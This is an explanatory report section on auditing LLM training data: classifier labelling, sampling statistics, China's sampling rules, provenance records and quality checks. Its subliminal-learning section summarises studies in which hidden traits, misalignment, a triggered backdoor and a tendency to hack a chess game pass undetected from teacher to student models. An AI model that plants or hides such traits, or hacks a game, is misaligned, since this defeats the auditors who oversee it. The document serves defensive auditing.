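A web address rarely reveals what a page is about, and there are too many addresses to review. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, found more than 14 million website names in a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl, nearly all with fewer than a thousand documents. The researchers therefore designed 24 subject categories and 24 format categories, and trained small classifiers to apply them.

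"Organize the Web" sorts web pages by subject and format. The researchers drafted category definitions from existing web directories, had a large language model label some pages, and revised the definitions where the model's choices looked wrong or uncertain. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they trained a model with 140 million parameters to imitate it, first on a million labels from a cheaper model and then on 80,000 from the large one. They found that a page's subject reveals little about its format. This supports recording both, since a news report about explosives and a tutorial on making them share a subject but pose very different risks.

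The subject classifier agreed with the large model on 93.5% of pages overall and 87.1% in its worst category. For the format classifier, the figures were 91.8% and 80.5%. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because Wettig and colleagues tested only on pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, which excluded 14% of pages for subjects and 21% for formats. The test also measured only agreement with the large model, so if the large model mislabels a kind of page, a classifier that copies the mistake still scores well.

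People need to check the classifier's labels. A sensible procedure is to draw a few hundred random documents from each category, hide the labels, and have two people label each document independently. The auditor can then count how often the classifier put documents from one category into another. Small categories need the most attention. If half the corpus is shopping pages and 0.5% is microbiology, a classifier that labels 1% of the shopping pages as microbiology doubles the apparent size of the microbiology category.

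A large developer can label every document. The company Essential AI labelled a 24-trillion-token dataset by subject, format, complexity and quality, using a classifier with half a billion parameters, according to *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025). An auditor with less computing power can label a portion. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) classified documents from about 0.25% of the files in one crawl, and used labels that others had already published where it needed labels for every page.

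Ready-made categories poorly suit safety work because their designers wanted to improve models' test scores. In Wettig and colleagues' scheme, biology and mathematics both fall under "Science & Technology". Chemistry probably does too, but chemicals as products fall under "Industrial". An auditor who knew the exact size of all 24 categories still wouldn't know how much text about viruses or nerve agents the model's training data contained. To measure that, the auditor has to write narrower categories with specialists and test a classifier for each one.

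### Stored share and trained share

Developers rarely feed everything they store to the model once and in equal measure. They skip part of some sources and repeat others. An inventory of the disks can therefore give a misleading picture of what the model learned from. The trained share of a source is:

trained share = (its stored tokens × its number of passes) ÷ (the same product summed over all sources)

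A pass is one complete use of a source in training, so using half of a source counts as 0.5 passes. If a corpus contains 0.05 trillion tokens from a small source and 10 trillion tokens of web text, the small source makes up 0.5% of the stored data. If the developer makes four passes over the small source and 0.8 passes over the web text, the model trains on 0.2 trillion tokens from the small source and 8 trillion from the web. The small source then makes up 2.4% of the training tokens, nearly five times its stored share.

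Ai2 publishes both sets of figures for Dolma 3. The percentages of stored data and the passes below come from dividing its token counts.

| Source | Stored tokens | Share of stored data | Share of training mix | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 billion | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
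| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 0.37% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 0.23% | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.68 |

The share of mathematical web pages is seven times as high in the training mix as in the stored data. Ai2 chose the proportions by training many small models on different mixes and estimating which mix would give the best results on a set of tests.

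The averages don't show how much repetition varies within each source. Ai2 divided the web pages by subject into 24 groups, used a classifier to split them further into 20 levels of quality, and repeated the better pages more often, up to seven times. In its example, Ai2 discards the worst 40% of pages and uses the best 5% seven times. A well-written but dangerous technical page could easily land in the top group, so the auditor should check both whether each flagged document is in the corpus and how many times the model was trained on it.

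The data used in a late stage of training can differ considerably from the rest. After the main run, Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on 100 billion tokens of selected material, about 58% of which came from sources that it labels synthetic. When this stage is combined with the main run, synthetic data makes up only about 1% of the total. The inventory should list each stage separately because the combined figure hides this difference.

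Even a published mix may not match the training run exactly. Ai2 stopped the main run of its larger model at 5.5 trillion tokens instead of the full 5.93 trillion. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) handle this problem well by distinguishing the data pool they assembled for each stage from the tokens they trained the model on. In the first stage, they used about 20 trillion of the pool's 23 trillion tokens. They list the stored tokens, number of passes and resulting share for every source, including those they considered but did not use. An ordinary inventory would not show that they trained the model on one set of German web pages 8.4 times, or that the German share of the data rose from 7.2% in the first stage to 15.3% in the second. They warn that their source-level counts for these two stages are approximate because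 the counts come from dataset publishers who used different tokenizers.

Some developers change the data mixture during training. *Motif 3* (2026) describes adjusting the mixture at every step of a 12.5-trillion-token run. A single table of planned proportions can't describe such a run, so an auditor would need logs of the tokens drawn from each source.

*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, separates three quantities worth requesting by name: the supply each source holds after cleaning, the unique tokens the developer selected for training, and the training exposure, which includes repeats. The supply figures are mostly estimates from every sixteenth document, while the count of unique tokens is exact. Exposure is usually the most relevant to what a model may have learned.

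### What a random sample can show

When no classifier is reliable enough, a random sample is the best way to estimate how common something is. The estimate's precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the corpus size. If 5% of documents in a random sample of 4,000 contain advertising, the true share is probably between 4.3% and 5.7%, whether the corpus holds ten million documents or ten billion.

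Rare material is a different matter. Suppose reviewers read 4,000 random documents and find no instructions for making a weapon. If a fraction *p* of the corpus contained such instructions, the chance of picking one clean document would be 1 − *p*, and the chance of picking 4,000 in a row would be (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 4,000 times. To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, the auditor finds the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

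(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n* for a sample of *n* documents

For 4,000 documents the limit is about 0.075%. That sounds reassuring until the auditor applies it to the whole corpus.

| Random documents read, with no hits | Highest prevalence still plausible | Documents this allows in a corpus of 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 7.5 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300,000 |
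| 10 million | 0.00003% | 3,000 |

At a minute per document, one person could read 4,000 documents in about 67 hours. A sample of 100,000 would take most of a working year, and 10 million would take more than 80 working years. Reading random documents is therefore an impractical way to find a few hundred that an attacker has planted, or to rule out the presence of a small collection of dangerous papers.

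The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognise every dangerous document they read. If they miss half, the limit doubles. The sample has to be drawn at random from the whole corpus, since the first 4,000 documents in a file may all come from one website.

Auditors can learn more from the same amount of reading with stratified sampling, which means dividing the corpus into groups, called strata, and taking a separate random sample from each. Ai2's stored data contains about 10 billion documents, of which 101 million are academic PDFs. A simple random sample of 4,000 documents would include only about 40 PDFs. If none of those was hazardous, up to 7% of all the PDFs still could be, or about 7 million documents. If the auditor instead sampled 2,000 PDFs and 2,000 other documents and found nothing hazardous, the upper limit for PDFs would fall to about 0.15%, or 150,000 documents. The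 limit for all other documents would double to 0.15%, so this split would suit an auditor worried about virology papers but not one worried about hate speech on forums.

Ai2 sorted web pages into 480 groups by subject and quality level. An auditor could use these groups as strata and take more documents from the ones that seem most likely to contain a hazard. To estimate prevalence in the whole corpus, the auditor must weight each result by the size of its stratum. Suppose 2% of the sampled PDFs mention a certain pathogen, against 0.1% of the other documents. If PDFs are 1% of the corpus, the overall prevalence is 0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.12%. Pooling two samples of equal size without weighting would give 1.05%, almost nine times the weighted estimate.

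All these figures are shares of stored documents. To measure what share of the training text was hazardous, an auditor should weight each document by its length and the number of times it was used in training, or sample from the training logs.

### Correcting a classifier's count

A classifier can examine far more documents than people can, but it makes errors, so the number it flags can differ from the number that are harmful. Two measures describe these errors: sensitivity, the share of harmful documents it flags, and specificity, the share of harmless documents it does not flag.

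Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity flags 1% of a corpus. Because it wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless documents, and nearly all documents are harmless, about half of its flags must be false. The exact correction is:

true prevalence = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-flag rate)

A classifier might flag 1% of a corpus, catching 90% of the harmful documents and wrongly flagging 0.5% of the harmless ones. This false-flag rate is 100% minus the classifier's specificity. The estimated share of harmful documents is then (1% − 0.5%) ÷ (90% − 0.5%), or about 0.56%. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, the classifier flags 100 million, of which about 50 million are harmful, and misses almost 6 million other harmful documents.

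Small errors in the specificity figure can greatly change the corrected count. If the true specificity were 99%, false positives could account for every flag, and the corpus might contain no harmful documents. If an auditor tests the classifier on 1,000 harmless documents and it wrongly flags five, the measured specificity is 99.5%, but with so few errors the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about 98.8% to 99.8%. The corresponding estimates of prevalence run from zero to about 0.9%. Auditors therefore need to test a classifier for rare material on tens of thousands of harmless documents before they can rely on a corrected count.

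Those documents should come from the corpus under audit, because accuracy can vary widely between corpora. Elazar and colleagues used fixed text patterns to find phone numbers, then checked 100 matches by hand in each corpus and adjusted the totals. In C4, 92 of the 100 matches were real phone numbers, compared with seven in LAION-2B-en, a corpus of image captions.

Their check is a good model for estimating false flags, but finding what the patterns missed requires reading documents the classifier did not flag. In the example above, a sample of 4,000 unflagged documents would contain only two or three harmful ones, too few to estimate sensitivity well. The auditor could sample more heavily from documents the classifier nearly flagged, or collect known harmful documents and measure how many the classifier flags. The second method is easier but tends to overstate sensitivity, since known harmful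 documents are probably the more obvious ones.

### China's sampling rules

China has set numerical rules for sampling training data. They first appeared in National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), known as TC260-003. It told companies that offer generative AI to the public in China to carry out two checks:

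- People should examine at least 4,000 random items from the whole corpus, and at least 96% should pass.
- Keyword searches, classifiers and similar tools should examine a random sample of at least 10% of the corpus, and at least 98% should pass.

An item passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks. These include discrimination, copyright infringement, unfair competition, promoting terrorism and inciting the overthrow of the socialist system.

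The successor, national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), as the standard is titled, keeps the same sample sizes and pass rates but applies them separately to text, images, audio and video. This is an improvement because the old sample of 4,000 might have included only a few dozen images from a corpus that was 99% text, whereas the new standard calls for a separate sample of 4,000 images. But it lists these checks in an appendix of reference methods, while the 2024 document required them in its main text.

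Both documents also require companies to assess each source, whether a website, a supplier or an open dataset, before and after collecting from it. Companies must reject a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy".

The hand check is well designed for its purpose. With 4,000 items and a 96% pass mark, a corpus can pass with up to 160 failed items. A corpus with 3% bad items will almost always pass, and one with 5% will almost always fail. The standard also requires companies to filter all their training data, so a check on the filtered data measures how much bad material the filters missed.

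However, a corpus of 10 billion documents could contain 300 million bad ones and still almost certainly pass. The rules also treat every failure alike. A company could find 100 bomb-making manuals in its sample and pass, as long as it found no more than 60 other bad items. Some dangerous material might not count as a failure. The 2024 document tells companies to pay attention to the risk that AI will help create biological or chemical weapons. But neither version lists technical knowledge about such weapons among the 31 risks, so an ordinary virology paper would probably pass.

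The machine check covers so much data that sampling error almost disappears. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, a 10% sample contains a billion. If a perfect detector found nothing in that sample, we could be 95% confident that the whole corpus contained no more than about 28 bad documents. Real detectors make far too many errors to support that conclusion, and the rules require classification models to cover certain risks but set no minimum accuracy. A classifier with 99.5% specificity and 90% sensitivity would pass a corpus in which up to 1.7% of documents were bad. If its sensitivity were only 50%, it would pass one with up to 3%. A company can therefore improve its result by using a less sensitive classifier, though the hand check limits this.

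The keyword rules are more detailed. The library must have at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each of the eight political and public-order risks and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. Companies must update it at least once a week. The rules set no minimum for the other 14 risks, which include privacy violations.

The source rule may do more to keep out concentrated harmful content, because a website full of extremist material would fail even if it were a tiny part of the corpus. But an entire open dataset can count as one source, so the same website could get in as part of a much larger collection. The rule also sets no sample size. If a company checks 20 documents from a source in which 10% are bad, there is roughly a 39% chance that it finds at most one bad document and the source passes.

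The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research centre that translated the Standardization Administration of China standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the speed of competition in the Chinese AI industry. A companion standard on pre-training and fine-tuning data, which China finalised in April 2025, may contain more demanding checks. CSET had not found a public copy of the final text when it published *Cybersecurity Technology*, its translation of the draft.

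## Tracing where the data came from

An inventory can show that 2% of a corpus is medical text without showing who wrote it, whether an AI model has since reworded it, or which files to remove if the advice turns out to be wrong. Answering these questions about provenance requires a good record of each source.

### What a usable record contains

A provenance record should let someone outside the data team find the source and repeat every step the developer took with it. Each source needs at least six kinds of entry.

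| Entry | What to write down | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The web address, seller or AI model, and any earlier dataset it came from | Judge the source, and find other data from it |
| Collector and date | Who copied or bought the data, and when | Ask the right person, and compare the data with an archived copy |
| Terms of use | The dataset's licence and the terms of each source inside it | Check whether the two conflict |
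| Transformations | Each program, its version and settings, and how many documents went in and came out | Repeat the step and look for unexplained losses |
| Version | An identifier and a hash for the files each step produced, and the training runs that used them | Confirm which files the model learned from |
| Approval | Who allowed the data into training, why, and on what conditions | Find out what the company knew when it decided |

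*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* treats an approval as a separate record that links to supporting documents such as a risk assessment. A waiver should also have a time limit or a defined scope. Otherwise, data allowed in for one experiment can stay in the corpus permanently.

### From a web page to a training batch

Suppose a hospital publishes a page about treating burns. A crawler copies it and stores the address, the time and the original file, so the record of where the page came from is still complete. Another program then extracts the main text and discards the menus and the footer, often along with the author's name and the copyright notice.

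Next, a deduplication program finds copies of the page on a dozen other websites and keeps only one version. If it keeps the newest, as Ai2's did, the recorded address could belong to an advertising site that copied the hospital's text last week. An auditor who reviews sources by domain would then judge the page by the wrong publisher.

The record of where data came from is often lost when people repackage it. For example, one group might publish cleaned web pages as a dataset, and another might merge it with forty others and release the result under a new name. The new documentation may cite the forty-one datasets but not the websites behind them. If a developer then asks a model to turn one of those pages into questions and answers, the new text has no web address.

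Finally, the training software converts the text into tokens, joins short documents together, cuts the result into sequences of equal length and shuffles them into batches. Unless the software keeps an index that links each sequence to its documents, nobody can trace a batch back to the hospital.

If the hospital later corrects a dangerous mistake on the page, a developer with a complete record of where its data came from can find every copy of the page and every question generated from it. Without that record, the developer can search for the original wording but will probably miss the rewritten versions.

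### The Data Provenance Initiative's audits

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and legal experts, has measured how often public datasets lack this information. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), examined 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections used for fine-tuning. Annotators gathered the licences listed on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three websites where researchers share code and data. They then looked for a licence that each dataset's creators had applied to the data itself. If they found several, they recorded the strictest conditions.

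The three websites listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. The annotators reduced this to about 30% by checking the creators' own papers and pages. They also judged the websites' labels too permissive for 16% to 29% of the datasets, often because someone had assumed that a licence for the code covered the data.

The missing and wrong labels overlap. By the audit's counts, about two thirds of the "too permissive" cases on GitHub had no label, although the creators had restricted the data to non-commercial or academic use. Missing labels were therefore a bigger problem there than wrong ones.

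Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, extended the work to 3,916 datasets (3,717 text, 95 speech and 104 video). They traced each one to its original sources, sometimes through a chain of code repositories, websites and papers, and compared the dataset's licence with the sources' terms. The first three rows below give shares of tokens for text and of hours for speech and video.

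| Measure | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data with a non-commercial licence | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| Data with a non-commercial restriction on at least one source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |
| Data whose licence is inconsistent with its sources' terms | 79% | 55% | 65% |
| Datasets with no licence information | 19% | 14% | 36% |

The 99.8% figure includes every text dataset with at least one restricted source, so it does not mean that nearly all the text is off limits. The restriction is often a clause in an AI company's terms that forbids using its model's output to build a competitor, and lawyers dispute whether such a clause binds people who did not generate the output themselves. The figures are better evidence that a dataset's label is a poor guide to the restrictions on its sources.

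Both audits covered popular public datasets, and the text datasets were mostly for post-training, so the audits can't show how well a frontier developer documents the data it crawls or buys. But a developer that downloads a public dataset also inherits the gaps in that dataset's records.

### Making records hard to alter

A company may be tempted to edit its records after an accident, but cryptography can make such edits visible. A manifest lists every file in a dataset with its hash, and the developer can sign the manifest with a private key that only the developer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the manifest and whether it has changed since.

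The developer can also hash the manifest, which produces one short value that depends on every file in the corpus. The developer could give an auditor this value before training, so the auditor can check the files against it later, without revealing anything useful about their contents.

Decisions need a different tool because the list of them keeps growing. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes an append-only log, where people can add entries but not change old ones. Each entry stores the hash of the entry before it, along with its own hash, which is computed from its contents and that earlier hash. If someone alters entry 40, a program that rechecks the log will find that the entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41.

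A chain of hashes can't by itself guarantee that nobody has altered or truncated the log, although the paper says this check confirms it. Someone who controls the file could delete the last ten entries and leave a shorter chain that still passes, or could change an early entry and recompute every later hash. To catch either change, somebody outside the company needs a copy of the latest hash. The paper suggests an external timestamping service as a way to strengthen the log, but an audit should require one.

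Even a perfect log shows only that its entries are unchanged, not that they were true when written. If an employee buys a scraped forum archive and records it as licensed journalism, the log will preserve the false entry. An auditor should therefore compare a sample of entries with evidence from outside the log, such as invoices, the seller's records or a public web archive.

Signed records are particularly useful when data passes between companies. A supplier can publish a signed pointer to an entry in its private log, with a few harmless details such as the dataset's hash. The buyer's auditor can then confirm that this is the dataset the supplier documented, without seeing the rest of the log. The paper demonstrates its logging with a small software library for fine-tuning and deployment, so it provides little evidence about the cost of logging a frontier pre-training run.

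### The descent of synthetic data

Synthetic data comes from a model, so the record should give that model's exact version, its prompts and settings, any text it was rewriting, and the filters the developer applied to the output. It should also identify the data the model was trained on. If some of that data was synthetic too, the auditor needs the same details about the model that generated it, and so on for each earlier model.

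Public datasets rarely record exactly which model generated their synthetic data. When Longpre and colleagues recorded which models had produced the synthetic datasets in their audit, the most common entry was "ChatGPT, version unspecified", at 15%. The name ChatGPT has covered many models with different training and faults. Many ordinary web pages now also contain AI-written text that nobody can reliably trace to a particular model.

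### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Research on subliminal learning gives developers a strong safety reason to keep these records. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's output that has nothing to do with the trait. In a 2025 study reporting the effect, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything that referred to the trait. They then fine-tuned another copy of the same model on what was left. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that this student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

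A likely reason is that the teacher and student start with the same weights. Fine-tuning a trait into the teacher moves its weights in a particular direction, and training the student to imitate the teacher on almost any task tends to move the student's weights in the same direction. Cloud's team proved that a small enough step of imitation from a shared starting point cannot take the student further from the teacher. The proof doesn't establish how large the effect will be.

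Gisler and colleagues tested whether traits could also pass through ordinary prose. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal, then had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects. Another model discarded any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. Training on the rest raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19 points and for eagles by 11, but the effects for three other animals were small or not statistically significant. They then gave the teacher that had been told to love dolphins sentences that insulted dolphins. Its faithful paraphrases still raised the student's preference for dolphins by 18 points, although a reviewer reading them would have expected the opposite effect, if any.

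van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect but found that it varied greatly between models. It was strong in a Qwen model, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. In one test, a Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student that had trained on data from a neutral teacher. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell one teacher's number sequences from the neutral ones. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

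Favourite animals and politicians are fairly simple traits. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tried to transfer more complicated ones:

- **A skill.** A student trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved at counting letters from 27% to 60%.
- **A backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour with a trigger.** The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on the teacher's number sequences, the student did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names.
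- **A tendency to cheat.** The teacher hacked a chess game that it couldn't win fairly. A student trained on its numbers tried to hack the game in 58% of attempts, compared with 11% for the original model.

In the French and chess results above, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which carry more information than the text it produced. A lineage record should therefore state whether a student trained on a teacher's text or its probabilities. If it trained on probabilities, an auditor who has only the text would be missing some of the information the student learned from.

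### How far the danger extends

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reason to doubt that this is a general problem. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights alone. In the paper's experiments, the effect grew and then shrank as the add-on got larger, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. If this holds for frontier models, pre-training may pose little danger, because it adjusts all the weights.

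Relying on that would be premature. OpenAI doesn't reveal how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether Cloud's results with GPT models depended on LoRA. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) also reproduces the effect in a small digit-recognition network that doesn't use LoRA.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) as in training, but in only 13% when it had none. Its rate before training was 9%. This dependence makes the effect fragile, but also easier to miss in testing. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls through ten generations of models, each trained only on numbers its predecessor generated.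 The last generation still mentioned owls in 21% of its answers to questions about animals. With an empty system prompt it never mentioned them, although measurements of its internal activity still showed a shift in the original teacher's direction.

Transfer between unrelated models seems to be harder. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. The same synthetic dataset could therefore be risky for one model and harmless for another, and a developer can't tell whether it is risky for their model without knowing which model generated it.

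*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an important exception, in which the teacher wrote none of the data. Researchers took existing pairs of better and worse answers and kept those for which a hidden instruction most increased the teacher's preference for the better one. Training on this selection strengthened the hidden trait in four unrelated models. Developers routinely use models to filter and rank data, so a lineage record should name the models that chose the data as well as those that wrote it.

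### Where content inspection fails

In these experiments, the trait does not depend on the meaning of the text, which is what people and ordinary classifiers look for. Researchers are developing other checks that examine how data would affect a model. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the weight changes a dataset would cause were correlated with the trait they had given the teacher. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that identifies and prevents trait transfer without harming the student's performance on its task.

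These checks are promising, but it is too soon to depend on them. Madl trained student models on a teacher model that tended to agree with users even when they were wrong, and excluded from the training signal the words that marked agreement or correction. The students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency, and four kinds of audit failed to detect it in two model families. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can also acquire a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the same one, so a test for a single trait may miss the change.

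An auditor can use lineage records to find which teacher model to test and, if it turns out to be faulty, which datasets and student models to examine. The records can't reveal a hidden trait by themselves, so this approach would fail if nobody recognised the teacher's fault. Gisler and colleagues suggest that it may work where content checks fail, though they did not try it.

The records also have to be detailed. In the paraphrasing experiment, GPT-4.1 nano wrote both the neutral data and the data that carried the trait, and only the system prompt differed. A log with only the model's name would have had identical entries for the two datasets.

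### Whether the records are worth their cost

For the most part, tracing licences serves copyright holders more than public safety. A licence reveals almost nothing about how dangerous the data is, since a freely licensed paper on viruses could be far more hazardous than a pirated novel. Yet licences take up much of the tracing effort. Longpre and colleagues call the search for original sources onerous, especially for terms and licences.

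Concern about copyright can make safety records worse, because developers who don't publish their sources for fear of lawsuits may also avoid recording them. Still, much of the work of tracing a licence is finding the data's original source, which a safety auditor also needs.

The records that matter most for safety often take little storage or labor to keep. An address, a date, an identifier and a hash fit in 200 bytes, so storing them for 10 billion documents would take about two terabytes. Software can log its own versions and settings. People are needed mainly to describe sources and approve their use, and a developer has far fewer sources than documents. Reconstructing this information years later takes more work, as the Data Provenance Initiative's volunteers found when they had to search about 500 papers for the origins of text.

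Good records can also help a developer explain a model's behaviour. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 8 billion parameters to name the dataset behind an answer whenever a prompt included a special marker. The models chose correctly among five datasets about 96% of the time, but the datasets covered quite different subjects, which probably made the task easier than it would be with a real corpus. A separate small classifier did slightly better, at 98%. Both methods require the developer to already know the source of each training example.

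A developer that can't document everything equally well should start with post-training and synthetic data. These sets are smaller, so thorough records take less work, and problems in synthetic data are the least likely to be found by reading the text. For safety purposes, the licence entry can be brief, but the entry for a teacher model should include its full system prompt.

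## Testing quality and integrity

Good records show where data came from, but a well-documented source can still contain spam, mistakes or sabotage. Auditors therefore need to test the data itself. Quality is how accurate and useful the data is as training material. Integrity is whether the data matches its records and is free of corruption and tampering. Most quality problems are common enough to measure with a sample. Tampering is harder to detect, because it can involve far fewer documents.

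### Six indicators

| Indicator | How to compute it | A bad reading | The risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate rate | The share of documents or passages that repeat another | Many copies left after the developer has removed duplicates | The model memorises the repeated text, including any personal details |
| Garbled or mislabelled text | The share of a hand-checked sample that is broken, boilerplate or in the wrong language | Much higher rates in some languages than in others | Unreliable output in those languages |
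| Factual error | False claims as a share of the claims checked | The same false claim on many websites | Confident wrong answers, for example about medicine |
| Quality-classifier scores | The spread of scores that a small model gives the documents | Reviewers reject many high-scoring documents | The developer keeps bad text and may train on it repeatedly |
| Machine-written text | Known synthetic data, plus an estimate for web pages | A sharp rise from one crawl to the next | The model picks up other models' mistakes and traits |
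| Benchmark contamination | The share of test questions that also appear in the corpus | Matches with a test that the release decision depends on | Test scores give a false picture of the model |

None of these indicators has an agreed pass mark. An auditor can compare a result with those from earlier versions of the corpus or from public datasets, and should read some of the documents behind any unusual result.

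Duplicates are the easiest to count. Exact copies have the same hash. To find near-copies, a program breaks each document into overlapping sequences of words and compares them:

similarity = sequences found in both documents ÷ distinct sequences found in either

If two pages have 100 distinct sequences each and share 90, they have 110 distinct sequences between them, so their similarity is 90 ÷ 110, or about 82%. Developers commonly treat pages with a similarity above 80% as duplicates. A corpus of 10 billion documents has far too many pairs to compare directly, so developers use MinHash, which gives each document a short signature that similar documents are likely to share.

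The result of deduplication depends on where the developer looks for copies. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. For the previous version, the team looked for duplicates only within each crawl or collection, and on average 52% of the text segments were unique. For the new version, it searched across all the crawls in most languages, and the figure rose to 73%. To save computing power, the team still used the narrower search for English, Russian and Chinese. A developer that calls a corpus "deduplicated" should therefore specify how widely it searched.

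### Garbled and mislabelled text

Automatic language labels can be badly wrong. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) hand-checked samples from 205 language corpora in five public datasets. At least 15 of the corpora had no usable text, and in many others less than half the sentences were acceptable.

Data in widely spoken languages now scores much better on this measure. Oepen and colleagues had native or fluent speakers read an average of 348 random documents in each of 23 languages. They estimate that at most 1% of the English documents were in the wrong language. But 66% to 75% of the "Bosnian" documents were in another language, mostly Serbian, as were 19% to 31% of the "Asturian" documents, often Spanish. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) gives a rate of 31% for Asturian in the previous version,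 so the Asturian data may not have improved at all.

For some small languages, nearly all the data is unusable. In *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, Signoroni and Rychlý (2026) applied the 2021 method to Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland, by checking 100 examples from each dataset. One dataset, NLLB, nominally has more than 8 million pairs of matching Lombard and English sentences, but only one of the 100 sampled was usable. In HPLT 3.0, 12% of the sample was usable, and much of the rest was in related languages such as Romansh and Piedmontese. The sample from a third dataset, CulturaX, would have passed a check of language alone because it had no text in the wrong language, but 93% of it was boilerplate, nearly all from bot-written Wikipedia entries about towns and stations.

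A sample of 100 is large enough to expose failures on this scale, but the results depend on who reads it. Signoroni and Rychlý judged 25% of the English–Lombard pairs in the WikiMatrix dataset to be usable, whereas Kreutzer and colleagues had accepted 12%. Reviewers can disagree far more when the category is vague. For HPLT 3.0, one reader marked 34% of Czech documents as "unnatural" and another marked 1%. Auditors should therefore publish how often their reviewers agreed.

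They should also test the software that assigns the labels. *CommonLID* (2026) provides web text that people labelled line by line for this purpose. While preparing it, the researchers noticed that many non-English samples contained a significant number of English lines, which a single label for the whole page would hide.

### Machine-written text and quality scores

Machine-written text can quickly become a large part of a corpus. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) gave an AI agent tools for exploring the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a public web dataset, without telling it which defects to expect. In all three runs, the agent found a machine-generated content farm spread across 2,851 web hosts. The farm made up 5.3% of the Slovak documents (1.4 million) but 12.3% of the words, because its pages were long. It was almost absent before 2022 but made up 38.7%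 of one crawl in 2023. A native speaker who didn't know where each document came from judged 14 of 19 documents from the farm to be defective, compared with 2 of 25 chosen at random.

The farm had passed FineWeb2's filters, and 86.6% of it would have passed stricter ones. High scores from quality classifiers can also be misleading. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that developers usually train these classifiers on stand-ins for quality, such as resemblance to Wikipedia or educational value. Fluent nonsense can score well on these measures. An auditor can check a classifier by reading random documents from each band of scores. Errors in the top band do the most damage, because a developer may train on those documents several times, as Ai2 did. The lowest bands are also worth checking, because a classifier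 may reject good writing in minority dialects.

The Slovak farm was common enough that the same model also spotted it without an agent, when Šuppa and colleagues showed it 300 random documents. The agent's main advantage was that it turned each finding into a test that anyone can run on the next version of the corpus. The tests took 0.7 seconds to check all 26.5 million documents because they relied on information the dataset's makers had already computed, such as web addresses and language scores.

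The total share of machine-written text is much harder to estimate. The developer should know how much synthetic data it made or bought, and an auditor can count the pages from known content farms. For the rest, the auditor would need a detector, which will make mistakes and may miss text from newer models. The auditor can measure how often the detector wrongly flags human writing by running it on pages crawled before 2020, since very few of them can have come from a modern language model. The text it misses is harder to measure, so the auditor should present the total as a rough estimate.

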